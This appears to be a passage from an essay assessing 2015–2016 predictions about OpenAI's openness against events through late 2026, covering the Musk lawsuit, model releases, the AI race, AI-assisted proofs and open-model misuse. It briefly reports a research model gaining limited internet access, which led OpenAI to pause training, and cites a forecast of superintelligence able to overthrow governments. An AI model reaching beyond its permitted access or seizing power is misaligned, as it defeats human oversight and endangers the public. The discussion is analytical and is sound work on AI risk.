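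Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He argued that the decision would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His chances look poor, since challenges to this kind of ruling very rarely succeed, according to Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. Gonzalez Rogers also pointed out that the jury had decided a question of fact.

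There was still no sign of an appeal ruling in late November 2026, when the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn (2026) reviewed the litigation. It reported that Musk's companies and OpenAI would meet in a Texas court in March 2027, in a separate case about an alleged chatbot monopoly. If Musk won his appeal in the Oakland case, a court would still have to decide whether his gifts had created a trust, and might then have to interpret "when applicable".

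## Have the critics' predictions held up?

OpenAI did not stay open, though no court has decided whether it had promised to. It began withholding work in 2019, and by 2023 it was keeping almost everything about its best model secret. The critics' predictions are hard to test because most of them concerned a leading laboratory that gave everything away, and no leading laboratory has done so. However, other companies released powerful models, and the race to develop AI became about as close as the critics had feared.

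### How OpenAI closed

Bostrom thought nobody could rely on a laboratory's openness, because it could share its work early on and stop later. OpenAI would have proved him wrong if it had kept sharing once this went against its interests, or if it had tried to stop and failed.

OpenAI gave some warning in its charter of April 2018, where it said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. Sutskever had privately told Musk something similar two years earlier.

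| Model | What the public got | What OpenAI kept | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a small version, then larger versions in stages | The full model, until November 2019 | Fear of fake news, spam and impersonation |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | A detailed paper and paid access | The weights | Revenue, the difficulty of running so large a model, and control over misuse |
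| GPT-4, March 2023 | Paid access and test results | The weights, size, data and training method | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | The weights of two models | The training data, and the weights of its stronger models | Wider access, especially for organisations with small budgets |

OpenAI used the nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model to look for misuse, and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. By then the delay was achieving little, because two recent graduates of Brown University had trained a similar model in August with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

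OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge that competition had been the more important reason so far, but that he expected safety to matter more as models improved.

Altman's best-known second thoughts came in January 2025, just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. A Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. According to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side of History'* (2025), he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. But he came nowhere near repeating what he had told Levy. In the rest of the sentence, which people often leave out, he said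 that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

The gpt-oss models followed in August, about six months later. They were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2, and they were weaker than the models it sold. Before the release, OpenAI tried to train a version that was as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell below its threshold for high risk. This was close to how Alexander had hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would decide what to share.

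In late 2026 OpenAI still keeps the weights of its leading models private, but it gives away some of what they produce. On 6 October it posted 722 mathematical papers, according to *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026). Anyone can use a proof without access to the model that found it. This arrangement resembles the meaning of "open" that Sutskever gave Musk, in which everyone shares the fruits but OpenAI keeps the science to itself.

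Bostrom was right to doubt that promises of openness were credible. Despite its promise, OpenAI stopped being open when its models became valuable, long before anyone had a superintelligence. Reddel's suggestion that laboratories would drift towards complete openness looks wrong for OpenAI, which mostly moved in the opposite direction. Closing early did at least mean that OpenAI did not need to recognise in time when openness was becoming dangerous, although its motives were largely commercial.

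### Did openness make the race closer?

Bostrom's main prediction was that sharing science and code would bring more developers close to the leader, who would then find it hard to stop. This prediction would have good support if gaps between developers shrank when leaders published and grew when they didn't, and if leaders said they wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone. A leader that stopped for six months and kept its position would be evidence against it.

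The gaps between open-weight models and the best models are small. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. In August 2026 Alexander put the lag at about six months. These estimates use different measures, so the lag has not necessarily doubled. They also compare only released models, and companies have better ones in private. The mathematical advance described in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (August 2026), for example, came from an unreleased research version of Claude.

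But OpenAI's leads were short even when it was secretive. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's GPT. Small start-ups produced competitors to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, just as quickly. OpenAI had not released the weights of GPT-3 or DALL-E. If its openness had been the main reason rivals kept up, they should have fallen behind once it stopped sharing. Instead, Altman told the Reddit users in 2025 that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

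OpenAI's rivals had several ways to keep up:

- They could read its earlier papers. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published measurements showing that language models improved predictably with more data, computing power and size, which told everyone else what to buy.
- They could hire its staff. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.
- They could learn from its products. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training a model on ChatGPT's answers, against its terms of use, and a company can do that without seeing any code.

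In 2023, Alexander himself put most of the blame elsewhere. He wrote that people worried about AI had wanted to leave DeepMind alone to go slowly, and that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI. He thought the team that remained after Musk left did everything it could to challenge others to a race, and he mentioned the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot three months later. Over roughly a year, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which he considered something of an overreaction. ChatGPT was a closed product, and it would have shown investors and competitors that a chatbot could attract an enormous number of users even if OpenAI had never published a paper.

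The effect of OpenAI's openness can't be cleanly isolated, because Meta and then several Chinese companies began releasing weights as OpenAI closed. Its openness probably had a modest effect on the race, mostly through the papers it published up to 2020, while its existence and products probably had a larger one. These effects fit Hoffman's complaint, that OpenAI made the world less safe by competing at all, better than the narrower complaint about sharing.

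Bostrom's claim about pausing has held up well, whatever made the race close. OpenAI paused twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. These pauses show that a leading company can stop, but the September pause lasted 11 days, and Bostrom was worried about safety work that takes six months.

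Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wants a law to make longer delays possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI #197* that Amodei also listed steps Anthropic had already taken alone. So a company in a close race can take some precautions by itself. Amodei's request for legislation to cover the rest is what one would expect from Bostrom's argument, although a law that binds every company also protects those already ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a concern Hibbard had raised earlier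 about government.

OpenAI's charter also addresses the problem by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In 2023 Alexander called this a great start, but asked who would decide whether another project qualified. By November 2026 some forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, yet OpenAI was still competing. It may believe that no rival qualifies, and since OpenAI itself decides which projects do, nobody can show that it has broken the promise.

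### Attackers and open models

Altman predicted that many good AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Serious harm that attackers could do only because someone had released a model would be evidence against this prediction, but finding that the same releases helped defenders at least as much as attackers would support it.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods weren't new, but AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

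This supports the critics up to a point, because a company can close a criminal's account but can't take back downloaded weights. But some of these attackers were using closed models through resold accounts, and more might do so if open models disappeared. The agency's advice also suggests that ordinary defences still work, which favours Altman's view.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried to reduce the danger before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the increase. Hacking draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the weights can also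 try to train the missing knowledge back in.

The best recent argument for keeping some things closed comes from cryptography. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods private. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and others joined them in urging a rapid move to newer standards. He adds that such discoveries could be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Sutskever promised Reddit users in 2016 that OpenAI would be extremely thoughtful about distributing a result like this, and so far it seems to have been.

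Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. If an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses six months after the announcement, it would do so in about June 2027, as the two companies were finishing. The gap may be longer than six months, because the models that made the discovery were ahead of anything on sale. Many other organisations will take longer to switch.

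Open models have also done a lot of good. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company. Safety researchers can examine the numbers inside one, which they can't do through a paid service. In 2025, Anthropic released a tool for tracing how a model arrives at an answer and demonstrated it on small open-weight models from Google and Meta, so that people outside the big laboratories could use it.

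OpenAI's founders originally feared concentrated power, and Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a version of that fear in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He writes that people who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want everybody to share it, rather than let a small group in one country decide who gets first-class treatment. Open models from several countries make that kind of exclusion harder.

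Nobody has added up these benefits and harms. On the evidence so far, open models have made familiar crimes easier and useful technology cheaper, and they haven't caused a catastrophe. This record reflects better on Altman than Alexander's parable did, but Alexander was writing about giving away a superintelligence, which nobody has built.

### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, an AI goes from a cow's intelligence to proving the Riemann hypothesis in only a month. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. AI has now helped to prove it, so we can compare the example with what happened.

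Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, compiles, and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

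The certificate does not mention Claude, but in a statement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". According to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work. This is quite different from Alexander's picture of an AI doing it unaided.

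Earlier progress was also visible. In 2020, GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly less than a third of the time. Williams recounts that exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a new result on a related question while trying. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems with a million-dollar prize. One of its October papers proved a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis.

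AI took at least six years to get from unreliable multiplication to the Riemann hypothesis, so the one-month jump Alexander described did not happen. His single scale of intelligence doesn't describe these systems well either. Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding, and such a system wouldn't fit at any one point between a cow and a human.

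However, people who could see the progress still misjudged how soon the proof would come. In August, Scientific American wrote that the problem was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Professional-standard forecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to a post by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their estimate was about nine years too late.

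This matters for any plan to publish openly at first and stop later. Daniel, the commenter who told Alexander that weaker AIs would provide a warning, was right that there would be weaker AIs to study. But a laboratory that had relied on those forecasts and planned to stop publishing two years before AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still have been publishing when the proof appeared.

It is harder to tell whether AI will advance as quickly outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof automatically, so an AI can try repeatedly and learn from what works. Yudkowsky expects this method to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, and he thinks that includes improving AI itself. If he is right, takeoff could be much faster than progress over the last six years. If AI research depends more on judging which experiments are worth running, and nobody can check that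 judgement quickly, the proof is weaker evidence of how fast that research will speed up.

Other evidence points towards acceleration without a sudden jump. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning, in documents filed for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such documents, but this risk is an unusual one to include.

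AI is already far beyond cow-level intelligence, so a leap from there to superintelligence within a month now looks very unlikely. The remaining progress could still be faster than the progress so far. Alexander's case against openness requires only that AI change too quickly for people to respond, not that the change take exactly a month. If a government takes two years to pass a law, a change within one year would be too quick.

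### Computing power as the bottleneck

Bostrom did not know whether hardware or software would limit progress. He guessed that a single company was more likely to get far ahead through a breakthrough in algorithms than by controlling most of the world's computing power, which he described as fairly widely distributed. Hibbard thought only a few institutions would be able to run the first human-level AI.

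Hibbard's guess has held up better for training. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Few organisations can pay that much, and no breakthrough in algorithms has given any of them a lasting lead.

But his expectation that the leaders would use their machines efficiently has held up less well. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments and staff, but it was still far less than many people had thought a model of that quality would need. Better methods can evidently reduce the hardware needed by a lot, so published research remains valuable to a rival with fewer chips.

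High training costs give a laboratory some protection if it publishes its code, but none if it releases its weights. These costs have therefore weakened the critics' objection to publishing science and code, and made releasing weights the more important decision.

In his 2023 post, Alexander discussed an argument that this is a reason to hurry. If researchers find all the easy algorithmic improvements now, later progress will have to come from buying bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they hold back, an AI might discover those improvements by itself and become vastly more capable before anyone noticed. The argument would also favour publishing early. Alexander was sceptical of it because hurrying would trade time safety researchers had now for time they might have later, and because the argument relied on companies behaving well at the end.

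### What the critics think now

Bostrom remains interested in the leader's ability to pause, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows. He has also looked for ways to spread the benefits of the technology without spreading the technology itself. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he considers opening ownership of the companies that build AGI by letting people and governments around the world buy shares. This develops his earlier suggestion that rival laboratories hold shares in one another, and it suits a world in which the leading laboratories have already stopped sharing their work openly.

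Alexander's views have changed more. He is no less worried about AI, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) he attacked the psychologist's public arguments that AI might not be so dangerous, calling them dishonourable. But he no longer treats openness as the main problem, and he has moved closer to a strategy he doubted in 2023, in which "the good people" race ahead, build up a lead and use it to work on safety at the last moment. He pointed out then that DeepMind and OpenAI had each thought they were establishing a lead, and each had lost it.

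In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander wrote a post called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that people at reckless AI companies should resign and warn the world. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the post in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but says Alexander still supports a global pause and objects mainly to people who advocate nothing except SURA. Buterin describes the fallback he wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, use the time to make it safe, and release it just before a less careful competitor caught up.

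That is Dr. Good's plan from 2015, with a head start and a secret design. Alexander presents it as a fallback if governments fail to agree, so he can consistently support it and still prefer a pause. Buterin finds it uncomfortably like the plans of people who only want their own country to win. He argues that both amount to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and that we are the good guys, so we should build it first. The fallback also depends on the developer in Dr. Good's position having good intentions, which Hibbard had questioned in 2016.

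Paul Christiano, who defended OpenAI against Hoffman in 2017, has become more alarmed as well. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano wants the leading developers to stop improving their algorithms until security and safety research have caught up.
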